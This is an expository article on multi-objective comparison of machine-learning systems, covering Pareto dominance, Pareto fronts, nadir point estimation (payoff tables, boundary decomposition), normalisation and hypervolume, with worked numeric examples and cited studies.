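# Pareto dominance, Pareto fronts and nadir points in the evaluation of machine-learning systems

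## Comparing systems on several criteria: dominance, fronts, ideal and nadir points

Pareto dominance is a rule for comparing alternatives on several scores. One alternative dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The alternatives that no other alternative dominates form the Pareto set. Their scores form the Pareto front, and the worst value of each score along that front gives the nadir point. The terms come from multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with minimising several functions at once. Machine-learning researchers use them to compare trained systems because users usually care about cost, speed and safety as well as accuracy.

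Even with only two criteria, the best system can depend on the buyer. Suppose one system costs a dollar per task and gets 30 per cent of tasks wrong, while another costs twelve dollars and gets 10 per cent wrong. A firm that sorts holiday photographs would probably choose the first and a hospital the second, because they differ in how much they would pay to avoid an error, which the scores don't show. Both buyers can reject a third system that costs twenty dollars and gets 15 per cent wrong, since the twelve-dollar system is cheaper and more accurate. This is a case of dominance, where the scores alone settle the comparison. Where neither system dominates the other, the choice requires a further judgement.

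The ideas began in economics, and textbooks usually credit Francis Edgeworth (*Mathematical Psychics*, 1881) and Vilfredo Pareto. *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2012) traces the concept to a 1906 passage in which Pareto described a state of society where any small change benefits some members and harms others. Koopmans gave a formal definition for production in 1951, and Kuhn and Tucker brought the concept into optimisation the same year. None of them used Pareto's name, which Ehrgott first finds in journal articles on optimisation from 1970. A separate field, multi-criteria decision making, developed around the practical side of choosing between options on several criteria. *Short MCDM History* (Steuer and Zionts) follows it from goal programming in 1955 to an international conference in 1972.

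### Comparing two systems

Let m be the number of criteria. Each system A has an objective vector f(A) = (f₁(A), …, fₘ(A)), the list of its scores. By convention, smaller is better on every criterion. Larger is better for accuracy, so it must be negated or, more readably, restated as an error rate, so that 88 per cent accuracy becomes 12 per cent error.

| Relation | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
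| A weakly dominates B | fᵢ(A) ≤ fᵢ(B) for every i | A is nowhere worse |
| A dominates B | fᵢ(A) ≤ fᵢ(B) for every i, and fᵢ(A) < fᵢ(B) for at least one i | A is nowhere worse and somewhere better |
| A strictly dominates B | fᵢ(A) < fᵢ(B) for every i | A is better everywhere |
| A and B are incomparable | fᵢ(A) < fᵢ(B) for some i, and fⱼ(A) > fⱼ(B) for some j | each is better somewhere |

These definitions have been stable for decades. *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2002) lists all four, and *Benchmarking Stopping Criteria for Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) defines dominance and weak dominance in the same way. Strict dominance implies dominance, and dominance implies weak dominance. Weak dominance also holds between identical vectors, in both directions. For any two systems A and B, exactly one of the following is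 true: A dominates B, B dominates A, their scores are equal, or they are incomparable.

The dominance rule needs very little information. It compares cost only with cost and error only with error, so the result is the same whether costs are in dollars, in cents or on a logarithmic scale. As Zitzler and colleagues point out, its only assumption about preferences is that anyone would prefer the dominating alternative. But because it uses so little information, the rule ignores the size of a difference, and an advantage of a hundredth of a percentage point counts as much as one of twenty points.

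### The Pareto set and the Pareto front

For a list T of systems, the Pareto set P(T) contains every system in T that no other system in T dominates. The Pareto front is the set of their objective vectors, {f(A) : A in P(T)}. The following example uses seven invented systems, scored on cost in dollars per task and error in per cent.

| System | Cost | Error | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 30 | none |
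| S2 | 2 | 20 | none |
| S3 | 4 | 16 | none |
| S4 | 5 | 12 | none |
| S5 | 12 | 10 | none |
| S6 | 4 | 22 | S2, S3 |
| S7 | 20 | 15 | S4, S5 |

With only two criteria, sorting is the quickest way to find the front. We sort the systems by increasing cost, break ties by lower error, and go down the list, keeping a system only if its error is lower than that of every system before it. S1 comes first, so we keep it. S2 and S3 lower the error from 30 to 20 and then to 16, so we keep them too. S6 has the same cost as S3 but an error of 22, so we drop it. We keep S4 and S5, which lower the error to 12 and then to 10, and drop S7, which comes last with an error of 15. The Pareto set is {S1, S2, S3, S4, S5} and the front is {(1, 30), (2, 20), (4, 16), (5, 12), (12, 10)}.

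The slower way is to check every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n systems, or 21 here. One system dominates the other in only four pairs. S2 strictly dominates S6, and both S4 and S5 strictly dominate S7. S3 also dominates S6, but not strictly, because the two cost the same. The other 17 pairs are incomparable, including all ten pairs within the front.

Incomparability differs from a tie. If one system ties with a second and the second ties with a third, the first and third also tie, but incomparability does not always carry over in this way. In the example, S2 and S7 are incomparable because S2 is cheaper and S7 is more accurate, and S7 and S6 are incomparable for the same kind of reason, yet S2 beats S6 on both criteria. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, accordingly distinguish incomparability from indifference, the relation between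 alternatives with the same scores, which does carry over.

The Pareto set consists of systems and the Pareto front of their score vectors, so the two can differ in size. If another laboratory built a system with the same scores as S4, (5, 12), neither system would dominate the other, and the Pareto set would grow to six systems while the front would still have five points. In Emmerich and Deutz's terms, dominance together with equality gives a partial order on score vectors but only a preorder on systems, because two different systems can have equal scores. The distinction matters to a buyer, who may have reasons outside the scores for choosing one of these systems over the other. Many authors nevertheless call the systems themselves "the Pareto front", and Ehrgott lists efficient, noninferior, nondominated and admissible among the synonyms for Pareto optimal.

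Ties on a single criterion produce a further category. A system is weakly Pareto optimal if no other system strictly dominates it, meaning that no other system beats it on every criterion. Every Pareto optimal system is also weakly Pareto optimal, but as *An accelerated primal-dual flow for linearly constrained multiobjective optimization* (2025) notes, the converse is not always true. The two categories coincide among the seven systems because S6 and S7 each have a rival that is better on both criteria. If S2 were removed, S6 would become weakly optimal, because its only remaining dominator, S3, is more accurate but costs the same. There would still be no reason to choose S6 over S3. The category matters mostly because some methods do not exclude such systems, and ties on price are common among commercial products.

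### Ideal, nadir and worst observed points

Three reference vectors describe the range of the scores. None of them need correspond to a real system.

| Point | In symbols | Seven systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | zᵢ = min of fᵢ(A) over A in P(T) | (1, 10) |
| Nadir | zᵢ = max of fᵢ(A) over A in P(T) | (12, 30) |
| Worst observed | zᵢ = max of fᵢ(A) over A in T | (20, 30) |

The costs on the front are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 12, and the errors are 30, 20, 16, 12 and 10. The smallest cost, from S1, and the smallest error, from S5, give the ideal point (1, 10). The largest cost, from S5, and the largest error, from S1, give the nadir point (12, 30). The worst observed point also takes into account S6 and S7, which are not on the front. S6 changes neither maximum, but S7 raises the largest cost from 12 to 20, so the worst observed point is (20, 30).

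The ideal point is the same whether one computes it from the front or from the whole list. Any system that dominates one with the lowest cost must have the same cost, so the best value on each criterion always appears on the front. The worst value may well belong to a dominated system, so the nadir point can differ from the worst observed point. Deb, Miettinen and Sharma (2009) stress that finding the nadir point is a different task from maximising each criterion in turn, because only Pareto-optimal solutions count. For a finite list with known scores, one can easily remove the dominated systems and take the maximum on each criterion among the rest. *Effective anytime algorithm for multiobjective combinatorial optimization problems* (2024) notes that computing the nadir point without the whole front is in general very difficult.

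Papers that evaluate learned systems often call the worst observed point the nadir, though Emmerich and Deutz call it the "maximal solution". The choice between this point and the true nadir affects results whenever someone uses it to put the criteria on a common scale. Suppose costs are rescaled so that the ideal is 0 and the chosen upper point is 1. With the nadir as the upper point, S5 has a rescaled cost of (12 − 1)/(12 − 1) = 1. With the worst observed point, it has (12 − 1)/(20 − 1), or about 0.58. S5 looks moderately priced on the second scale because the upper point is the cost of a system that no informed buyer would choose.

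The weak front can distort the nadir in a similar way. An eighth system at (1, 45) would cost the same as S1 and make many more errors, so S1 would dominate it. But no system is cheaper, so none would strictly dominate it. Taking the maxima over weakly optimal systems would then give a nadir of (12, 45) instead of the correct (12, 30). *Weak Pareto Boundary* (2025) defines the weak front separately and, like the definition above, takes the ideal and nadir points from the Pareto set alone.

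The box between the ideal and nadir points, with costs from 1 to 12 and errors from 10 to 30, contains the whole front, but it can also contain dominated systems. S6 is dominated and lies inside the box at (4, 22), so a system can be better than the nadir on every criterion without being on the front.

### From optimisation to evaluation

Most of this theory assumes a search over a set of feasible designs, usually enormous and often infinite, with a function that returns the exact scores of any design it is given. DESDEO's *A primer on interactive multiobjective optimization*, part of the documentation of a software framework for such problems, describes the front as usually uncountable and seldom fully known, and recommends treating it as a theoretical concept. Algorithms return what *Efficient search strategies for constrained multiobjective blackbox optimization* (2025) calls a Pareto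 front approximation. Zitzler and colleagues define an approximation set as any set of score vectors in which no member dominates or equals another. They note that this definition does not include quality, so even a poor set of mutually incomparable points qualifies.

Someone who evaluates trained systems has a finite list of candidates that other people have already built, and estimates their scores from a limited number of test tasks. Finding the true front would require the exact scores of every system available for the job, tested or not. The evaluator can therefore compute only an empirical front, which consists of the non-dominated points among the measured scores of the listed systems.

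An empirical front always exists, because every non-empty finite set has at least one minimal element, a general result stated by Emmerich and Deutz. For dominance the proof is short. A system with the smallest total score must be on the front, since any system that dominated it would be no worse on any criterion and better on at least one, and so would have a smaller total. In the example the totals run from 17 for S4 to 35 for S7, so S4 is on the front. (The totals add dollars to percentage points, so they are useful only for the proof and don't measure merit.) The same argument shows that every dominated system has a dominator on the front. If we start from S7 and keep moving to a system that dominates the current one, the total falls at each step, so on a finite list the chain must stop, and it can stop only at a member of the Pareto set. A buyer who judges by these scores alone can therefore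 ignore every system off the front.

An infinite set of designs can have an empty front. For example, if lower scores are better and there is a design with scores (1/n, 1/n) for every positive whole number n, each design is dominated by the next.

Two kinds of error can separate an empirical front from the true one. Leaving out good systems makes the empirical front too pessimistic. If all scores were exact, it could match the true front in places but never go beyond it. Measurement error can also make it too optimistic, because a lucky score may put a system ahead of where it belongs. S5 is on the front only because its error rate is two points lower than that of S4, a difference of ten tasks on a test of 500. If the real error rate of S5 were 12.5 per cent, S4 would dominate it, the ideal point would move to (1, 12), and the nadir would move from (12, 30) to (5, 30), reducing the front's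 range in cost by more than half.

### How the list and the criteria decide who is on the front

Emmerich and Deutz write that "Efficiency is always relative to a set of solutions." If S4 and S5 had never been tested, S7 would be on the front, since its error of 15 per cent would be the lowest on the list. The ideal point would then be (1, 15) and the nadir (20, 30). Conversely, adding a system at (3, 11) would remove S3 and S4 from the front because it would dominate both, even though their own results would not have changed.

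The nadir can move in either direction as the list grows. A new system at (1, 25) would displace S1 and lower the nadir error from 30 to 25, while one at (30, 9) would extend the front and raise the nadir cost to 30. The worst observed point, however, can only stay where it is or get worse. Eligibility rules can also change the front by removing systems from the list. In an example from Emmerich and Deutz, a BMW dominates a Lincoln limousine on price and top speed, but when the buyer rules out silver cars, the BMW is excluded and the Lincoln joins the front. Restricting a comparison to models with downloadable weights can likewise move a dominated model onto the front.

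Published results on language models show the same dependence. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of 53 models on 14 elementary arithmetic tasks and the average length of their answers in tokens, or word fragments. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 78.92 per cent of the problems correctly with about 379 tokens each. Of two variants trained to reason at length, Phi-4-reasoning reached 72.23 per cent with 6,066 tokens, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached 69.54 per cent with about 6,781. Phi-4 strictly dominates both, so it is the only model on the front when the three are compared. If only the two reasoning variants were compared, Phi-4-reasoning would be the only model on the front.

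The choice of criteria matters at least as much. The same study covers six sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Qwen3 model (billions of parameters) | Average tokens | Error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3,163 | 50.01 |
| 1.7 | 3,157 | 29.76 |
| 4 | 3,091 | 18.10 |
| 8 | 3,028 | 17.90 |
| 14 | 3,608 | 13.48 |
| 32 | 2,846 | 15.87 |

When the criteria are tokens and error, two models in this family are on the front. The largest model uses the fewest tokens and has a lower error than the four smallest, so it dominates all four. The 14-billion model is also on the front because it has the lowest error. If we also minimise the number of parameters, which largely determines how much memory a model needs, all six models are on the front. Up to 14 billion parameters, every increase in size lowers the error, so no smaller model dominates a larger one, and the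 largest model stays on the front because it uses the fewest tokens. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a model is "on the Pareto front" unless they know the criteria and the competitors. Even the two-criterion result is less certain than it looks, because the 32-billion model is only about two points more accurate than the 8-billion one, and the accuracy of each varied by about three points in the study's own figures.

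An extra criterion can add systems to the Pareto set, but it can remove a system only if that system ties exactly with another on all the existing criteria. Emmerich and Deutz overlook such ties when they say that an extra criterion can bring systems onto the front but never remove one. Their argument holds for incomparable systems, because if A is better than B on one criterion and B is better than A on another, no further criterion can change that. But if S4 and its twin are also scored on response time, with two seconds for S4 and three for the twin, S4 dominates the twin, which leaves the Pareto set. The front still keeps every combination of cost and error, since S4 remains at (5, 12).

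Adding a third criterion can also change the nadir on the first two. Suppose S7 answers in one second and every other system takes at least two. S7 then joins the front despite its high cost, which raises the nadir cost from 12 to 20. With two criteria, the nadir always comes from the two ends of the front, because the cheapest system on it has the highest error and the most accurate one has the highest cost. With three, the highest cost on the front can belong to a system like S7, which is neither the cheapest nor the most accurate.

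## Theory: how the nadir point is found

The nadir point is easy to read off a finite list of tested systems, as the seven-system example showed, but harder to find for a continuous family of models. A developer who can set a training penalty on running cost to any positive value has infinitely many possible models and can train only a few. The nadir point of those few is exact for the list, but the front of the whole family may extend well beyond that point.

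Even for such a family, the ideal point is fairly easy to find. As Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl (2000) explain in *Nadir Values*, m criteria require only m searches, each of which minimises one criterion and ignores the others. These searches can go wrong if the optimiser's only information is the scores of the designs it tries. *Enhanced Ideal Objective Vector Estimation for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) addresses this problem.

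The nadir is harder to find because the true nadir requires a search within the Pareto set, which is usually unknown. *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025) instead maximises each criterion over all feasible designs. Isermann and Steuer (1987), in *Computational experience concerning payoff tables and minimum criterion values*, state that the Pareto set is non-convex in all but the most trivial cases, even when every criterion and constraint is linear. A search that moves step by step towards worse values can therefore stop at a local maximum.

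### The payoff table

The oldest shortcut is the payoff table, which Benayoun and colleagues introduced in 1971. As Deb and colleagues describe it, one minimises each criterion separately, scores each resulting model on all the criteria, and writes its scores as a row. The largest entry in each column is the estimate of the nadir for that criterion. The table requires almost no extra computation, since the same m searches already give the ideal point.

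Four invented models, again with lower scores better, show how it can fail: a = (1, 3, 3), b = (3, 1, 3), c = (3, 3, 1) and d = (2, 2, 6). None dominates another. Model d has the worst third score, but it beats a on the second criterion, b on the first and c on both.

| Row of the payoff table | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, lowest on criterion 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| b, lowest on criterion 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
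| c, lowest on criterion 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Largest entry | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The table gives (3, 3, 3), but the true nadir is (3, 3, 6). Model d is not in the table because it is not the best on any criterion. The error has no upper limit. If d scored 600 on the third criterion instead of 6, it would still be on the front and the table would still give 3.

The table can also overestimate the nadir point. Suppose there is a fifth model, e = (1, 9, 9). Model a dominates it, but the two tie on the first criterion, so a search that minimises only that criterion may return either one. If it returns e, the largest entries become (3, 9, 9), and the estimate is too high on the second and third criteria. Lexicographic minimisation fixes this by minimising the first criterion, then minimising the second among the models that tie on the first, and so on. This always returns a Pareto-optimal model, so the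 table can no longer overestimate, although it still misses d.

Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl give an example from network design with eight Pareto-optimal solutions and a nadir point of (11, 8, 7). Two of these solutions tie for the lowest second score, and the payoff table gives (11, 7, 7) or (7, 7, 7) depending on which one the search returns. Both estimates have 7 instead of 8 as the second value, because the 8 comes from a solution with scores (6, 8, 3), which does not have the lowest score on any objective.

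Isermann and Steuer tested how common such errors are. They generated ten random linear problems for each setting and computed every corner of each front for comparison. The payoff table got the range wrong for 33 per cent of the criteria in problems with three criteria, 74 per cent with five and 83 per cent with seven. With five criteria, it missed 16 per cent of a criterion's true range on average, and 35 per cent on the worst criterion in each problem. The table was no more reliable on larger problems. In one four-criterion example, breaking ties corrected the table's only overestimate, but the number of corners outside the table's range rose from 6 to 12 out of 25. Ten problems per setting is a small sample, but the error rates are too high to be explained by a few unlucky cases.

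Recent papers still use this method. *Global Descent Method for Non-convex Multi-objective Optimization Problems* (2025) estimates the nadir from a payoff table in its experiments. *Generalized Normal Constraint (GNC)* (2026) builds a "pseudo-nadir point" from the separate minima and calls it the nadir point for short.

### Why two criteria are safe

With two criteria and careful tie-breaking, the payoff table gives the exact nadir point. Let p be the model with the lowest first score, with ties broken by the second score, and let q be the model with the lowest second score, with ties broken by the first. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl prove that the nadir is (f₁(q), f₂(p)). No model on the front can have a worse first score than q, because q has the lowest second score and would dominate it. The same argument with the criteria swapped shows that no model on the front can have a worse second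 score than p.

Tie-breaking is essential even here. If the earlier list of seven systems also included the dominated system at (1, 45), a search on cost alone could return it instead of S1 and raise the nadir error from 30 to 45. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) avoids this problem by taking the two minima over the Pareto set, and shows that the result holds for any two-criterion problem where those minima exist.

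The proof fails when there is a third criterion, because x can be worse than q on the first criterion and no better on the second, yet still be on the Pareto front because it is better on the third. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018) also points out this difficulty.

### Searching for critical points

Zheng and Wang (2024), in *Boundary Decomposition for Nadir Objective Vector Estimation*, call a point on the front critical for a criterion if it has the front's worst score on that criterion. One critical point per criterion is enough to determine the nadir. In the example, b and c are critical for the first criterion, a and c for the second, and only d for the third.

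Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl proved that one can find the critical points for a criterion by leaving that criterion out, which narrows the search. Suppose that, without the third criterion, some other model dominated d. That model would have to be worse than d on the third criterion, because otherwise it would dominate d on all three. Either it or a model with the same first two scores would then be on the full front with a worse third score than d's, so d would not be critical. A model with a very poor score on one criterion can therefore be critical only if its other scores are enough to keep it on the front.

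With three criteria, the nadir point can be found exactly by leaving out each criterion in turn and combining the Pareto fronts for the remaining pairs. Without the third criterion, models a, b, c and d score (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) and (2, 2), so a, b and d are Pareto optimal. Only b and c are optimal without the first criterion, and only a and c without the second. The three fronts together contain all four models. None is dominated when all three criteria are considered, so their largest scores give the correct nadir of (3, 3, 6). The drawback is that each smaller problem requires finding a whole front. Deb and Miettinen, in *A Review of Nadir Point Estimation Procedures Using Evolutionary Approaches*, expect methods of this kind to become impractical beyond three criteria.

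For linear problems, Isermann and Steuer proposed walking along the front instead, since its corners are connected by edges that also lie on it. They maximise their criteria, so the nadir value of each is its lowest value on the front. In their example, the walk started from the payoff table's 6.67 and got stuck at a corner with 3.60. It then found another edge of the front that crossed the 3.60 level and followed it to 3.50, the true minimum. *A Heuristic for Estimating Nadir Criterion Values in Multiple Objective Linear Programming* uses a similar walk that needs less computation but does not guarantee the exact answer.

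For non-linear problems, researchers turned to evolutionary algorithms, which maintain a population of candidate solutions, produce new ones by combining and altering them, and keep the best. Such algorithms normally try to spread the population evenly along the front. Deb, Chaudhuri and Miettinen (2006), in *Towards estimating nadir objective vector using evolutionary approaches*, instead directed the search towards the extremes. Deb and colleagues' 2009 paper describes a version that sorts the non-dominated candidates on each criterion and gives the highest priority to the best and the worst, the next highest to their neighbours, and so on. The 2006 method came close to the nadir on test problems with up to 20 criteria. Deb, Miettinen and Chaudhuri (2010), in *Toward an estimation of nadir objective vector*, added a local search to improve the extreme points and found one of their combined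 procedures reliable, again with up to 20 criteria.

Deb and Miettinen's review shows how much computation a search for the extremes can save. In one linear problem with three criteria, the first component of the nadir point is −3.64. In an earlier study, an attempt to cover the whole front gave an estimate of −5.06 after scoring 120,000 candidates. Covering only the edges of the front gave −4.36 after 360,000. Searching for the extremes gave −3.79 after 6,540, and a local search that scored another 204 brought the estimate to −3.64.

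In evolutionary searches, the nadir estimate can also be distorted by dominance-resistant solutions, which are nearly the best on some criteria and very poor on others. *A Survey of Normalization Methods in Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (He, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem. For example, a candidate at (1.01, 9, 9) is dominated by a, but the algorithm can detect this only if its population contains a or something close to it. Until then, the candidate looks non-dominated and raises the estimated nadir to 9 on two criteria.

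Many methods guard against this by keeping only selected points, but the selection may discard a critical point. Zheng and Wang demonstrated the problem on an artificial front with a nadir of (1, 1, 1.5). They gave the existing methods 225 points spread evenly over the true front, so the methods did not have to search for it. All ten estimates were still wrong, with third components from 1 to 1.39 instead of 1.5. The payoff table gave (1, 1, 1).

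### Boundary decomposition

Zheng and Wang's own method, boundary decomposition, also finds the critical points for a criterion by setting that criterion almost entirely aside. For criterion i, it gives each model x the single number

gᵢ(x) = maxⱼ wⱼ [(1 − α) fⱼ(x) + (α/m) Σₖ fₖ(x) − rⱼ], with wᵢ = 0.

The weights wⱼ are non-negative and at least one is positive, r is a lower bound such as the ideal point, and α is a small positive number. Because wᵢ is zero, criterion i enters only through the α term. That term adds a small multiple of every score, so a dominated model cannot tie with the model that dominates it.

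The method is a bilevel optimisation. The lower level finds the model with the smallest gᵢ for a given set of weights. The upper level varies the weights to make that model's score on criterion i as large as possible. For the third criterion of the four-model example, let r = (1, 1, 1) and ignore the tiny α term. With weights (½, ½, 0), models a, b and c each get 1 and d gets ½, so the lower level returns d. With weights (1, 0, 0) it returns a, and with (0, 1, 0) it returns b. The third scores of d, a and b are 6, 3 and 3, so the upper level selects d. Any first weight between ⅓ and ⅔ also gives d, provided the first two weights sum to 1. With only two criteria, a single weight remains, so the upper level has nothing to vary.

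Zheng and Wang prove that each critical point can be found with some choice of weights, provided that α is below a limit that depends on the trade-offs at that point. Moving from d to c improves the third criterion by five units and worsens each of the others by one, a ratio of M = 5. Their condition α ≤ m/((m − 1)M + m) then allows any α up to 3/13. Since M is unknown in advance, the user sets a maximum acceptable ratio instead. A low maximum excludes points that improve one criterion very slightly but make another much worse, so the resulting point can be closer to the ideal than the true nadir is. Some buyers may prefer that point, although it does not meet the definition of the nadir.

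They tested the method on 28 problem instances with three, five or eight criteria, running it 30 times on each. They compared it with two other algorithms, one that takes the largest scores in an evolutionary population and one that searches for extreme points. The table gives average errors for some of the instances. An error of 1 equals the front's whole range on one criterion.

| Test problem | Criteria | Population maxima | Extreme points | Boundary decomposition |
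|---|---|---|---|---|
| TN1 | 3 | 2.23 | 0.203 | below 0.001 |
| TN1 | 8 | 12.7 | 0.168 | 0.022 |
| DTLZ2 | 8 | 0.233 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| ML-DMP | 3 | 80.8 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| ML-DMP | 5 | 85.1 | 0.561 | 0.040 |

Boundary decomposition had an average error below 5 per cent on 26 of the 28 instances. The other two were engineering problems whose true fronts are unknown, so part of the measured error may come from the nadir values used for comparison. Twelve of the instances, including the TN1 ones, come from problems that Zheng and Wang designed to have awkward critical points, which probably favours the method. The extreme-point search was accurate on the standard DTLZ2 problem. Even the payoff table had slightly lower errors than boundary decomposition on nine instances, although its error was larger by more than 12 on the five-criterion ML-DMP problem. Boundary decomposition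 was the slowest of the three methods in the main comparison, taking about 22 seconds on the three-criterion TN1 problem, compared with 7 and 11 for the others.

These runs used evolutionary algorithms on both levels, so they could only approximate the nadir. *Boundary Decomposition for Finding Nadir Objective Vector in Multi-Objective Discrete Optimization* (Zheng and Wang, 2025) presents an exact version for discrete problems, such as assigning workers to jobs. It solves each lower-level problem exactly and uses the result to rule out regions of the upper-level search. If the front is finite, the procedure ends after finitely many steps. On 720 random instances grouped into 24 problem types, it was significantly faster than two earlier exact methods on every type, and faster than a third on 16 types and slower on two. It still takes much longer as criteria are added. The median time for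 assigning 15 workers to 15 jobs was under three minutes with four criteria but about 85 minutes with five, and three of the 30 five-criterion instances exceeded the time limit. The three older methods exceeded it on all 30.

### Rescaling scores by the ideal and nadir points

The main practical use of the nadir is normalisation, the kind of rescaling applied earlier to the cost of S5:

rescaled score = (score − ideal) / (nadir − ideal).

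With the true nadir, the whole front fits in a box with sides of length 1. (If one model is best on everything, the ideal and nadir coincide and the formula fails.) The ideal point of the four models is (1, 1, 1), and the three nadirs from the payoff-table example give these rescaled scores:

| Model | True nadir (3, 3, 6) | Payoff table (3, 3, 3) | Payoff table with e (3, 9, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
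| a | (0, 1, 0.4) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| b | (1, 0, 0.4) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0.25) |
| c | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0.25, 0) |
| d | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.125, 0.625) |

A nadir that is too low stretches a criterion's rescaled scores, and one that is too high compresses them, which can change which model looks best. Suppose a buyer adds up the rescaled scores and chooses the model with the smallest total. Under the true nadir, a and b tie for first place with 1.4 each. Under the payoff-table nadir, a, b and c all tie at 2. Under the inflated nadir, a alone comes first with 0.5.

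Optimisation algorithms that normalise during the search can suffer more, because their nadir estimate affects where they search next. He and colleagues ran one such algorithm with and without normalisation. On a problem whose criteria had very different scales, normalisation spread the solutions evenly over a front that the algorithm had covered badly without it. On another problem, where the scales were similar, normalisation made the results worse. They explain that early nadir estimates are often poor, which distorts the scale and misdirects the search, and this makes the next estimate worse.

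*Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) defines the nadir by the payoff table, though it notes that other authors distinguish this "pseudo" nadir from the real one. It also states that the rescaled front lies within the unit box. Model d is a counterexample, since its third score becomes (6 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 2.5. Scores above 1 can affect the hypervolume, which measures the region that a set of points dominates, out to a chosen reference point. If the reference point is 1.1 on every rescaled criterion, d lies outside it and adds nothing to the hypervolume, even though d is on the front.

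## Theory: scoring a front by hypervolume from a reference point

Dominance compares two individual systems, but researchers often want to compare whole sets, such as all the models that each of two training methods produces. The usual approach is to give each set a single number, its hypervolume. This requires a reference point r, normally worse than every system that ought to count. Emmerich and Deutz define the hypervolume of a set A as

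HV(A, r) = volume of {b : b ≤ r, and a ≤ b for some a in A}.

The region contains every combination of scores that is no worse than r and that at least one system in A matches or beats. With two criteria, the hypervolume is the area of this region. If the criteria are cost and error, each point b in the box between the ideal point and r can represent a buyer with a maximum price and a maximum error rate. If buyers are spread evenly over the box, the hypervolume divided by the box's area is the share of buyers that A can serve.

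### Adding up the rectangles

With two criteria, we sort the front by cost and cut the region into strips. Each strip runs from one system's cost to the next one's, and the last strip ends at the reference point. A strip's height is the reference error minus the error of the system where the strip starts. The table shows this calculation for the seven systems with three reference points: the nadir (12, 30), a point further out by a tenth of the front's range on each criterion (13.1, 32), and the worst observed point (20, 30).

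| System | Strip of costs | Area at (12, 30) | Area at (13.1, 32) | Area at (20, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 to 2 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| S2 | 2 to 4 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2 × 12 = 24 | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| S3 | 4 to 5 | 1 × 14 = 14 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 1 × 14 = 14 |
| S4 | 5 to 12 | 7 × 18 = 126 | 7 × 20 = 140 | 7 × 18 = 126 |
| S5 | 12 to r | 0 × 20 = 0 | 1.1 × 22 = 24.2 | 8 × 20 = 160 |
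| Total | | 160 | 206.2 | 320 |

S6 and S7 have no strips because systems on the front already dominate everything these two dominate. The box between the ideal point and the nadir has an area of 11 × 20 = 220, so the front covers about 73 per cent of it.

*R2-based Hypervolume Contribution Approximation* (Shang, Ishibuchi and Ni, 2018) defines a system's contribution as the hypervolume of the whole set minus that of the set without the system. A system's strip is usually larger than its contribution. S4 has a strip of 126 at the nadir, but S3 would cover most of it if S4 were missing. Only the region between errors of 12 and 16, which is seven dollars wide, would be lost, so S4 contributes 4 × 7 = 28. S2 contributes 20 and S3 contributes 4. These three contributions are the same for all three reference points because the neighbouring systems bound each region.

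S1 and S5 contribute nothing when the reference point is the nadir. S1 has the reference error, so its rectangle has no height, and S5 has the reference cost, so its rectangle has no width. The same is true of the two ends of any two-criterion front, since they define the nadir. Removing both systems would leave the score at 160, even though the set would lose its cheapest and its most accurate system. Researchers therefore usually place the reference point slightly beyond the nadir. With a reference point of (13.1, 32), S1 contributes 2 and S5 contributes 2.2. With the worst observed point as the reference, S5 contributes 16, but S1 still contributes nothing because no tested system has a higher error.

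### What a larger hypervolume implies

Zitzler and colleagues call a set A better than a set B if, for every member of B, some member of A weakly dominates it, and the two sets are not equal. They assume that neither set contains dominated members. If A is better than B, and every member of both sets beats the reference point on every criterion, then A has the larger hypervolume. This holds because A covers everything that B covers and also has a member that nothing in B weakly dominates. Without such a member, the two sets would be equal. The combinations of scores just worse than that member lie in A's region and outside B's, and they take up some volume.

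The proviso about the reference point is necessary. The full front is better than {S2, S3, S4}, but both score 160 with the nadir as the reference point, because S1 and S5 do not beat the nadir on every criterion.

The converse of the theorem is false. If A has the larger hypervolume, we can conclude only that B is not better than A, so either A is better or the two sets are incomparable. Zitzler and colleagues show that an indicator that scores each set separately and always ranks the better set higher cannot establish more than this. Many other indicators establish less. Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, call hypervolume the only common indicator that always gives the better set the higher score.

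Using several indicators does not remove the limit. Some studies report one number for closeness to the true front and another for spread along it. Zitzler and colleagues proved that with two or more criteria and scores that can be any real numbers, no finite list of numbers computed for each set is enough to determine, for every pair of sets, whether one is better than the other.

The proof compares the sizes of infinite sets. On a sloping line where any move improves one criterion and worsens the other, all points are incomparable, so any selection of them is a possible front. Two different selections, A and B, must have different lists of numbers, because otherwise a rule that uses only the numbers would treat them alike in every comparison. If a point z belongs to A but not to B, and A has other members, then A is better than the set {z} but B is not, so the rule has to distinguish A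 from B. (A similar argument covers selections with one member.) But the line has more selections than there are finite lists of real numbers, so some selections must share a list.

Sets with a limited number of members are an exception, and these include every set that an evaluator will meet. One can interleave the digits of all the scores into a single long decimal, from which a rule could recover the whole set. Zitzler and colleagues regard this as a theoretical curiosity, since the size of such a number means nothing. They also prove that, even for comparing single systems, there must be at least as many indicators as criteria if one system is to weakly dominate another exactly when none of its indicator values is worse.

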